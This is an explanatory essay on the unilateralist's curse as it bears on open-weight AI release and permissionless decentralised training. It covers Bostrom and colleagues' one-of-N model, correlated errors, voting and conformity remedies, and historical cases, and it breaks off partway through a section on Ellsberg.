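# The Unilateralist's Curse and Permissionless AI Training and Release

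## Open weights, permissionless training and who decides

The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of many well-meaning parties can take a step that affects everyone. If each goes by its own judgement, harmful steps happen more often than they should. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named the pattern and found examples in nuclear physics, journalism and biotechnology. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because many developers now publish their models as files that anyone can download, and a few projects train new models on computers that strangers connect over the internet, all without needing outside permission.

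### Weights, and two ways of sharing a model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a program with billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. In the first and most expensive stage, pre-training, the program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions.

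In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of that money goes into producing the weights, which are easy to copy. A model with 72 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 144 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary external drive.

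Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data to suit it to a task or change how it responds. It is usually far cheaper than pre-training. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model pre-trained on about 1.1 trillion fragments of text and then fine-tuned for conversation on 14.8 billion, little more than one per cent as many. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to make it decline dangerous requests. Anyone else with the weights can also fine-tune the model, whether to translate a minority language or to stop declining such requests. A derivative model is one made by fine-tuning, merging or otherwise modifying a released model.

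With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface and receive only the answers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. Hosting gives the developer considerable control after launch. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, lists what a host can do: monitor for abuse, limit request rates, cut off accounts, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. The host can also see what its users type.

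Open-weight release means publishing the weights so that anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and modify them. The host loses control over every downloaded copy. Filters on the developer's servers do not come with the file, and further fine-tuning can undo the safeguards that fine-tuning put into the weights. The developer also cannot get the file back. Websites that distribute models can take one down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier to casual misusers, but this does not affect copies that people have already saved. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight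 models, so people who worry about release and people who practise it agree on this point.

People often call these models "open source", but the term mostly overstates what they get. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses it to mean that the training data and code are released as well as the weights, so that outsiders can replicate the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the information about data that the standard definition of open source requires. But who can act alone depends on who has the weights, because anyone with them can run and alter the model without knowing how its developer made it.

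Developers have options between keeping a model closed and releasing it fully. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from none for outsiders to full publication of weights, data and code with no restrictions on use. A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with auditors or a small group of users. It can adjust any of these arrangements until the weights leave its control.

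Small open-weight models run on a phone, but the largest need a lot of hardware to run and expertise to fine-tune. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that the leading open models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. The developers Lambert lists include Meta in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI in China, so the developers that could release a near-frontier model are already under the jurisdiction of different governments.

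### Decentralised training

Decentralised training trains one model on computers that belong to different parties and communicate over the internet, whereas an ordinary run uses one company's data centres. Some decentralised runs admit only approved participants. Others, such as the run that produced Covenant-72B, are permissionless, meaning that anyone who meets the technical requirements can join. Decentralised runs are still small. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* that the largest had used about a thousandth of the computing that went into the biggest conventional models.

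Permissionless training and open-weight release are distinct, and either can happen without the other. Lidin and colleagues published their weights, but Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a permissionless run in which each contributor's machine held only one slice of the model, a design meant to keep any single party from possessing the whole. A model can therefore have hundreds of trainers and no public weights. A single company can also train a model privately and then release the weights to the public.

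### Who decides

In practice, the developer alone decides whether to release a model's weights, with no shared standards to guide the decision, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Their main example is gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI delayed in July 2025 for more safety testing. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks to see how dangerous a modified version could become, concluded that it posed no greater danger than models already in circulation, and released it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. They may well have judged their models safe too, but outsiders had no common standard for checking any of the three companies' models.

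Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observed in *Beyond the Binary* that when one developer considers a model too dangerous for open release, another can release it freely with minimal evaluation. More than a year later, Tse and colleagues still found no consensus on what risk management open-weight models need.

A decider is a person, company, network or state that can take a given step without anyone else's consent. Who counts as a decider depends on the step. Only a handful of organisations can pre-train a frontier model, but once one of them has released the weights, anyone with enough hardware and skill can remove the safeguards and share the modified model.

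### Twenty nations and one aerosol programme

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the curse with an example from geoengineering. Suppose that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by emitting fine particles called sulphate aerosols. Each nation considers separately whether to do it. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the global average temperature drops by almost a degree.

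It does so for all twenty. The nineteen refusals did not change the outcome, because each actor could decide only about its own aerosols.

All twenty governments want what is best for the world, and none is reckless, but they disagree about what is best. Because the programme's value is so uncertain, some will overestimate it and others will underestimate it, and the government with the highest estimate is the one that acts. If the programme is harmful, one large enough overestimate is sufficient for it to go ahead, and such an error becomes more likely as the number of governments grows. The arrangement is therefore biased towards action even if no individual government is, because any one of them can act alone.

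If everyone who judges a step worthwhile takes it, then over many such decisions the group will take too many bad steps. The twentieth nation in the story may still have been right, because the other nineteen governments may have been too timid or missed something it saw.

The structure carries over fairly well when AI developers replace the nations and weight release replaces the aerosols. If twenty developers each hold a model of about the same capability, and nineteen keep their weights private because they judge that release would do more harm than good, the one that judges otherwise can still make the capability available to everyone by publishing. The motives differ from the original case, though. Strictly, the curse concerns parties who misjudge while trying to do right by everyone, whereas AI developers also want to win customers and undercut rivals. A company that foresees the harm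 and publishes anyway for profit is a more familiar kind of problem. Real releases probably involve both misjudgment and commercial motives, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed to a given decision.

### The decentralist claim

Supporters of open weights and decentralised training also worry about one party deciding for everyone, but the party they have in mind is a company or a government. If the most capable models run only on a few companies' servers, those companies decide who may use them, for what and at what price, and governments can pressure the companies. Supporters argue that no company or government could decide for everyone if capability were spread widely.

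Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, warns of "extreme power asymmetries" if a few entities control the models on which everything else depends. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August 2026, argues that having only a few closed models creates single points of failure. Alex Gladstein, who works with activists through the Human Rights Foundation, sees the state as the danger. His essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight with an AI assistant. The authorities may get hold of what she types into a hosted assistant, but if she runs a downloaded model on her own laptop, they have no company to ask for it.

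Both complaints can be true. Open weights let the most optimistic developer decide for everyone that a capability will be released, while closed weights let whoever holds them decide how far everyone else may use it. The Microsoft letter nearly concedes the first complaint. It says that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, though its signatories think the risk is worth taking.

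### Two mistakes

A mistaken release does more harm than good, and a mistaken withholding keeps back a model whose release would do more good than harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows for both, noting that some models might enable acute forms of misuse if their weights were open, while others might hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power if their weights stayed closed.

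A mistaken release causes harm when people remove the safeguards to use the capabilities underneath, or when well-meaning people weaken the safeguards by accident while fine-tuning for something else. The harm from mistakenly withholding a model is harder to see, because it consists of things that do not happen. A researcher who needs direct access to the weights cannot study how the model works, and a hospital that may not send patient records to an outside server cannot use it. Withholding can even slow defenders more than attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that it delays only those who have no other route to a comparable capability, and that a well-funded attacker may be able to steal weights or turn to a foreign model sooner than the volunteers who maintain public software can find a substitute. Commey does not conclude that release is therefore right.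 The paper's model compares four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, and each came out best under some assumptions.

The two mistakes also differ in that a developer can reverse a decision to withhold a model but not a decision to release it. If it wrongly withholds the model and releases it later, the loss can be serious but is limited to what people would have done with the model in the meantime. This is a reason to give mistaken release extra weight when the potential harm is large. The reason is much weaker when the model is not capable enough to be dangerous, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk in that case.

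How often capabilities are mistakenly released or withheld depends on who has the power to act. If any developer may release on its own judgement, one misjudgement is enough to cause a mistaken release, but a beneficial capability is withheld only if every developer able to release it holds back. Permissionless arrangements should therefore produce few mistaken withholdings and more mistaken releases. If a single gatekeeper decides, such as a government agency, one misjudgement is enough to cause either mistake, and the gatekeeper may also have interests of its own. Requiring several parties to agree to a release makes mistaken releases rarer and mistaken withholdings more common.

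No arrangement eliminates both mistaken releases and mistaken withholdings, so the choice between arrangements depends on how often each mistake would occur and how bad it would be. A rule that prevents one mistaken release but causes ten mistaken withholdings is not worthwhile if the release would have led to somewhat better phishing emails, but it probably is if the release would have led to a pandemic.

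## Why the most optimistic of many decides

When any developer may release on its own judgement, the risk of a mistaken release depends on how many developers could act and how often each misjudges. Bostrom and colleagues express this relationship in a short model.

### The one-of-N model

N deciders, who all want what is best for the world, each consider whether to take the same step. None of them knows its true value to the world, V*, which may be positive or negative. Each estimates that value with some error, d, and takes the step if the estimate, V* + d, is above zero. The errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, and they are independent, so knowing one decider's error doesn't help predict another's. The step happens if at least one decider takes it.

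Suppose the step is harmful, so V* is negative. A decider goes ahead by mistake only if the error is large enough to lift the estimate past zero, which means that d has to exceed −V*. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. The chance that any given decider makes the mistake is then

p = 1 − F(−V*)

For the step not to happen, all N deciders must hold back. Each does so with probability 1 − p, and because their errors are independent, all of them do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

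P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In their worked examples, Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, so V* = −1 describes a step whose harm is about as large as a typical error in judging it. A lone decider wrongly takes such a step 15.9 per cent of the time. The probability that someone takes it rises to about 50 per cent with four deciders, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with twenty, even though each is as competent as the lone decider.

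The more obvious the harm, the more deciders it takes before one is likely to misjudge it. At V* = −3, only about one decider in 740 would misjudge the step, yet the chance that someone takes it is 13 per cent with 100 deciders and 74 per cent with 1,000. N is small for the original release of a frontier model, so the danger there comes mainly from steps that are hard to judge. Far more people can change weights that are already public, so someone will probably take even a step that almost everyone recognises as harmful.

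Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper behind the published article, that beneficial steps are rarely missed. With five deciders and a step whose true value V* is +1, all five hold back about once in 10,000 times, but at least one of them takes an equally bad step more often than not. If each decider instead had a veto, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council do, the most pessimistic one would decide. The good step would then be blocked more often than not, and the bad one would be taken about once in 10,000 times.

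A lone optimist would act too often, which is a separate problem. Adding more deciders pushes P, the probability that at least one acts, towards certainty even if they lean towards pessimism. The exception is a step so bad that no possible error could make it look good, because then p, each decider's probability of acting, is zero and so is P.

### The winner's curse and the jury theorem

Economists knew a version of this from auctions. When several bidders compete for something worth about the same to all of them, the one with the highest estimate of its value usually wins. Even if the average estimate is accurate, the winner is usually the bidder who overestimated most, and so tends to overpay. This is called the winner's curse. It gets worse with more bidders, even if each is just as accurate, because the highest of more estimates tends to be further above the true value. If errors are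 normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest of five estimates is on average about 1.2 too high, the highest of twenty about 1.9, and the highest of a hundred about 2.5.

A bidder who overpays loses their own money and so has good reason to be more careful at the next auction. In the unilateralist's curse, everyone shares the loss, and the decider who caused it may never find out how large it was.

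Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, gives a more hopeful result for majority votes. If each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority of them becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. A majority vote in effect follows the middle estimate, where errors cancel. The same people with the same errors decide worse when any one of them can act alone, because the outcome then depends on the highest estimate, where errors don't cancel.

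Having many competent judges protects against a harmful decision only if something combines their judgements. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers twenty independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time. The majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, although at least two advisers are on each side in 61 per cent of cases. That disagreement is harmless in a vote. But if the advisers were deciding whether to take a harmful step, and any of them could take it alone, at least one would do so 88 per cent of the time.

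### When everyone makes the same mistake

Independence is the model's least realistic assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" in real votes, because voters read the same newspapers and share the same blind spots. One way to relax it is to split each decider's error into a part that everyone shares and a private part:

d = √r × (shared part) + √(1 − r) × (private part)

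Both parts are unit normal, and r is the correlation between any two deciders' errors. The weights keep the spread of the total error the same as before, so changing r changes the correlation between deciders without changing p. The political scientist Krishna Ladha used a similar device for jury votes in 1993, according to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026).

At r = 1 the private part vanishes, so everyone forms the same estimate, a thousand deciders behave like one, and P stays at p. At r = 0 the original formula applies. Values in between reduce the curse less than one might expect.

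| Deciders | V* = −1, r = 0 | V* = −1, r = 0.5 | V* = −3, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 2.7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 84% | 13% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 96% | 74% |

With 100 deciders and r = 0.5, a harmful step at V* = −1 still goes ahead roughly 84 per cent of the time, more than five times as often as with one decider. This is because the private part of each decider's error still differs, and the largest of the hundred private errors is usually enough to make that decider act.

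Correlation also weakens the obvious remedy, a majority vote. If errors were independent, a vote among enough people would almost never approve the step. At r = 0.5, a majority approves it about 8 per cent of the time however many people vote, because the shared error is sometimes large enough to mislead most of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a jury theorem that allows for shared errors, in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

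AI developers' errors are surely not entirely independent, because developers judge danger partly with the same kinds of test. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested models on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that biological misuse would require. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and that the top scores were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. If several developers rely on a test like this and it omits something a real attacker needs, or includes something an attacker doesn't need, they will all err in the same direction.

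Shared incentives are worse because they raise p itself as well as correlating the errors. Developers that gain users and prestige from releasing all have a reason to read an ambiguous result as a safe one, which shifts every estimate upwards.

Developers are also likely to make private errors. Özcan and colleagues found large differences in safety practices between developers and between jurisdictions. Companies that run different tests, or in some cases hardly any, will make different mistakes.

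Nobody seems to have measured r for release decisions, and the nearest evidence concerns the models themselves. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, although each came from a different company. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more overlap among more accurate models and among those from the same developer. The overlap persists in newer work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, and that a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

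These results come from models answering questions, and companies deciding on a release may agree much less, so the human range is probably the better guess for now. Developers would move towards the higher figure if they relied on similar models to assess their risks. Even if r were already 0.77, at least one of twenty deciders would take a step at V* = −1 about 45 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often as a single decider would. Correlation considerably affects the size of the curse, but only near-perfect agreement would remove it.

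### Error, risk tolerance, private gain and malice

A party may act while others hold back because it has misjudged the situation, is more willing to run a risk, expects to profit, or wants to cause harm. Only misjudgment produces the unilateralist's curse proper, but people often use the name for all four. The difference matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Thomas Austin's release of wild rabbits in Australia is a fairly pure case of error. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century. Austin, a landowner, did so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues use the story because the result was so clearly bad. Better information, or a habit of asking why nobody else had done it, might have stopped him.

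Developers can also disagree because they tolerate different levels of risk, without either being wrong about the facts. Two developers could agree on a release's benefits and on a one per cent chance that it contributes to a disaster, and still disagree about whether to go ahead. Csaszar and Eklund (2026) studied what happens to such differences inside organisations in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*. If any one member can approve a project, the organisation acts roughly on the most favourable view any member holds of that project, which makes it more risk-seeking, whereas requiring every member's approval makes it more risk-averse.

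The economist Martin Weitzman's *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015) models the case in which parties want different things. It describes the opposite of climate policy's free-rider problem, in which cutting emissions is expensive and each country would rather let others pay. The example is again aerosol cooling, which is cheap enough, at perhaps eight billion dollars a year, for a single country to do for everyone. A country threatened by flooding might want a lot of cooling while its neighbours want little or none. If the other countries cannot undo the cooling, the world gets the amount preferred by the country that wants the most. Weitzman calls that country the free driver.

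Countries in this model prefer different levels of cooling, and none of them makes a mistake. Each loses λ for every unit of cooling above its preferred level and 1 − λ for every unit below it. Weitzman proves that a vote in which any increase needs the support of at least a share λ of voters produces the level with the smallest total loss. He suggests λ = 3/4, which treats a unit of excess as three times as bad as a unit of shortfall and so requires a three-quarters majority. The proof depends on every country having the same λ. Weitzman calls the proposal naive, since countries rarely let an international vote bind them.

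Publishing the weights of an existing model fits the free-driver pattern quite well because it is cheap and irreversible, but training a frontier model is too expensive to fit the pattern.

Private gain can lead a company to release a model even though it expects harm. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, a July 2026 essay, argues that self-interest on all sides has largely captured the debate about open models. If that is right, what developers say about a release's effect on the common good is weak evidence of what they believe, whether they release or withhold.

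Competition can also push a worried developer to deploy first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of work. In one version, the worse a developer expects a catastrophe to be, the sooner it is willing to deploy, if it thinks its rival's safeguards are weaker than its own. The paper presents this as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but its developers act because of what they expect a rival to do, whereas the deciders in Bostrom and colleagues' model ignore each other.

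The model reverses for people who want to cause harm. They are drawn to actions with a very negative V*, so making the danger more obvious helps them choose one.

The right remedy therefore depends on who is acting and why. Sharing evidence can correct an error, but it doesn't help two parties who agree on the evidence and differ over how much risk to accept. They need a decision rule, such as Weitzman's supermajority, and some way to make the losing side comply. Liability or fines can deter a company acting for profit, but they hardly deter a developer who believes the release is good for the world or one beyond the reach of the courts. A developer racing a rival needs some assurance that the rival will hold back too. The only real options against a malicious actor are to keep them from getting the capability or to protect their likely targets.

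Appeals to restraint work best on the most conscientious deciders and do not sway the others. Reducing the number of parties able to act helps whatever their motives are, but supporters of open weights have the most reason to dislike this remedy.

### How a careful decider corrects for the curse

Experienced bidders deal with the winner's curse by bidding less than they otherwise would. They work out what the item is probably worth if everyone else values it less than they do, since that is when they would win, and bid accordingly. A decider can reason in the same way. Its choice makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so it should judge the step as if its own estimate were the highest in the group.

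Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each decider should be. They assume that the true values of possible steps and the errors in estimating them each follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. A lone decider should then act on any estimate above zero. With two deciders, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on an estimate above 1, which is the size of a typical error.

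Raising the threshold has a large effect. Suppose four deciders are considering a harmful step with V* = −1. At least one of them takes the step about half the time if they act on any positive estimate, but only about 9 per cent of the time if they require an estimate above 1. The higher threshold also makes them miss a good step with V* = 1 about 6 per cent of the time, which almost never happens with the lower one.

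To find the threshold, each decider has to know how many others there are, how values and errors are distributed, that the errors are independent, and that everyone else is using the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this, because value rarely comes as a single number and people fall well short of ideal reasoners.

*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) considers a simplified case in which agents want the same outcomes, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate. It shows that the best strategy they can all follow is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can improve the result by changing its own behaviour alone. Sometimes that strategy involves chance, with an agent acting on encouraging evidence only some of the time. In that case, an agent that alone changes its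 odds of acting does not worsen the result either, so the equilibrium still holds, but agents have little incentive to keep to it.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post that borrows from the theory of jury voting, takes this further. Suppose a release is equally likely to be good or bad, and each agent gets an impression that is right 75 per cent of the time. The agents know these odds and how many of them there are. They also know that the others share their aims and reason as they do, but they do not know one another's impressions.

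If all agents followed their impressions, one agent's choice would matter only when all the others held back, which they would do only if their impressions were unfavourable. With two or more unfavourable impressions against one favourable, the release is probably bad, so the agent with the favourable impression should hold back too. But if every agent reasons this way, nobody ever acts, so an agent learns nothing from the others' inaction and is back to trusting its own impression. The reasoning is consistent only if each agent with a favourable impression acts with a certain probability, which is about 15 per cent for 15 agents. Bostrom and colleagues had sketched the same solution in a footnote to their working paper.

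A bad release then happens about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if all 15 follow their impressions. A good release fails to happen about 18 per cent of the time. Adding more agents barely changes either figure, so a bad release does not become inevitable as a group of such agents grows. This corrects the common description of the curse as something that afflicts any group of altruists acting alone. But the post itself calls rational unilateralists "still rather lousy", and a majority vote among the same 15 would go wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

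The post is more hopeful than Bostrom and colleagues that real people reason this way. It cites experiments in which individual jurors responded to such strategic considerations, and a study of federal auctions in which companies bid as if they understood the winner's curse. Those companies knew they were in an auction and that rivals wanted the same thing, but an AI developer may not know how many others hold a comparable model.

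A developer also can't tell why the others are holding back, and the correction depends on inferring the reason. In the post, silence means that the others judged the release harmful. But a company that sells access to a closed model has a commercial reason to keep the weights whether or not releasing them would be dangerous, so its silence is weak evidence of danger. A rival that treats this silence as strong evidence may withhold a model it ought to release, while one that attributes it only to commercial motives may miss a real warning.

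Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that the curse often causes harm, because institutions already absorb many individual errors. He gives the example of a researcher whose software flags a promising malaria drug along with possible side effects. The researcher should pass the drug on even if competitors would not, because later stages of drug development are designed to catch side effects. Markets likewise benefit from entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most of those ideas fail. Where institutions work like this, the outcome may be fine even if an individual is too optimistic and knows nothing about the other deciders.

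Armstrong's exceptions are rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated fields, and new technologies, where the institutions have had little chance to learn. In 2016 he wrote that future AI fits all three, and he explicitly excluded the AI of the time. Open weights also lack the safeguards in his malaria example, where a drug must go through years of compulsory trials before anyone can sell it and a regulator can still withdraw it afterwards.

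## Deferring to the group, and the case against it

Where no institution is likely to catch a mistaken release, the parties who could make one have to restrain themselves. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for them. Under this principle, someone who acts for the common good and could take a step alone should become less likely to take it, by just enough that the group would no longer tend to act too often if everyone did the same. The principle also applies to vetoes, which people should become less likely to use.

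This sets a target but doesn't specify how to reach it. The deciders can talk until they agree, each can correct their own estimate, or each can keep their own opinion but let the group decide what they do.

### Talking it over or correcting alone

Talking helps when people disagree because they know different things or have made mistakes that others can spot. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, gives an example with assumed numbers. If ten organisations each misjudge a hard question 10 per cent of the time, the chance that none of them takes a harmful step is about 35 per cent. If reviewers inside and outside each organisation cut its error rate to 3 per cent, the chance rises to about 74 per cent. The essay also suggests bargaining, in which a party gives up a unilateral step in return for something else it wants.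 Bargaining could work even when the parties agree on the evidence but differ over how much risk to accept.

But the parties have to know who the others are, and talking can sometimes be dangerous in itself. A developer may be unable to convince its rivals that a training method is dangerous without teaching them the method. People also often still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational agents must have the same estimates if they start from the same beliefs and their current estimates are common knowledge among them. AI developers don't start from the same beliefs, and they rarely know what their rivals really think.

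A party can correct its own estimate without talking to the others, for instance by requiring stronger evidence before acting. The digital minds essay applies this idea to timing. A party that would act long before anyone else would probably be acting too early, so it should lower its estimate of the value of acting most for early action. For a developer, this may mean delaying a release, which is a smaller sacrifice than abandoning it.

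### Complying in action

Bostrom and colleagues sum up the remaining approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". Keeping one's own opinion helps the group, because a vote corrects errors only if the voters' errors are at least partly independent.

The simplest norm in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" is that the tallest person able to take the step decides, and everyone else holds back. Height has nothing to do with good judgement, but the norm reduces the number of people deciding from many to one. It offers no protection if the tallest person is biased, and hardly anyone would accept it.

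Even so, it does fairly well in the one-of-N model. The table is for five deciders whose errors are independent, and a step whose harm or benefit is as large as a typical error.

| Rule | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own judgement | 58% | 0.01% |
| One arbitrary member decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All act on the average of their estimates | 1% | 1% |

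Following existing institutions is a more realistic norm. In 2003, after two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons developers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information and seek outside advice. The agreement had no legal force, but it may have helped. The norm works only if an institution covers everyone who can act. Deferring to national law, for example, leaves the decision to the most permissive country. The institution may also be biased.

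If no suitable institution exists, the deciders can create one, as American microbiologists did when they paused recombinant DNA research in 1974. Alternatively, they can hold a majority vote, which requires a list of voters, a way to reach them, and losers who will accept the result.

When a vote is impossible, a decider can imagine one and act only if they predict that most of those able to act would be in favour. How well this works depends on how accurately they predict the others' views. If every decider assumed that the others agreed with them, the norm would change nothing. But it should restrain people who realise that they are unusually optimistic.

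Anonymous participants can follow only some of these norms. Strangers who have each downloaded the same weights can't tell who is tallest, and they can't hold a fair vote unless something stops one person from voting under many names. They can obey an existing rule, though it may be hard to catch those who don't. They can also imagine a vote or demand stronger evidence without identifying or contacting each other. Both require a guess at how many others there are, and imagining a vote also requires a guess at what the others think.

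Deferring to the group works only if nearly everyone complies. If 990 out of 1,000 strangers never acted and the other ten followed their own judgement, at least one of the ten would take the harmful step in the table about 82 per cent of the time.

People don't reliably correct for the curse without prompting. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, some with elected policymakers and doctors. The people who could each trigger an event shared a goal but had different information. They often triggered it when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They were also reluctant to be solely responsible for a bad outcome, which reduced excessive triggering when only a few people could act and knew the stakes were high. Those conditions fit a handful of frontier developers better than they fit thousands of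 people modifying a released model.

### The record of useful mavericks

Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority. In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues call it embarrassing that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun.

They have several replies. People may be more likely to remember the mavericks who succeeded than those who did damage. Or the mavericks may have been lucky. Many separate gambles on science could in effect have been one large bet that knowledge is beneficial, and a bet can pay off even if it was unwise. Or earlier generations may have been so deferential that the curse usefully offset their caution.

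These last two explanations have different implications. If mavericks were lucky, people should adopt the principle now. If the curse was offsetting too much deference, removing the curse could make things worse wherever that deference survives. The working paper compares this to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other. Bostrom and colleagues think science has become much less deferential since the Enlightenment, so the curse probably does more harm in science than it used to.

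Hornbein (2020) disagrees in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Hornbein argues that finding better ways of doing things is already hard, and that people still face plenty of pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to lawsuits and lost funding. A general principle of conformity would make improvement even harder. Hornbein accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need particular caution, but thinks that people working in them already understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. The post's examples of beneficial unilateralists include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis.

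Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis, and Tubman led people out of slavery. Both defied people whose aims they rejected, whereas the principle concerns people who share an aim and disagree about how to achieve it. A commenter on the post makes the same objection to the example of Galileo. Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century physician who urged doctors to disinfect their hands, is a better example because his colleagues also wanted their patients to live. But a hospital could try his method, count the deaths and stop if it failed. The digital minds essay accepts that freedom to act alone can help when any harm is minor and easy to reverse. Releasing a dangerous model's weights would not meet that condition.

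Altruists have also played a significant part in weapons technology. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which by Bostrom and colleagues' account set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. In 1979 the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb works and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Neither decision was made for profit and both mattered, though Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether either was wrong.

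Lewis and colleagues' experiments also count against Hornbein's view that people naturally defer too much, since participants usually acted too often. The evidence is limited, though, because participants in an experiment don't risk prison or the end of their careers.

Hornbein's stronger point is that opponents of an action should name specific harms. The curse is a reason to distrust a lone optimist's estimate, but it can't show that a particular release is dangerous. Another commenter proposes "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally" as a compromise, out of worry that conformity would discourage the independent thinking that groups need.

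### Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

Daniel Ellsberg is a harder case for the principle because he acted alone, on a matter of war, and many people think he was right. He worked at RAND, a research organisation that did much defence work, and had briefly helped to write a top-secret history of American decisions in Vietnam. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers* (2007), the study employed 36 analysts and only 15 copies existed. To read RAND's copies, Ellsberg needed the approval of two of the three officials who had deposited them. One was reluctant, but another spoke up for him, and once he had the papers he could copy them without anyone's approval.

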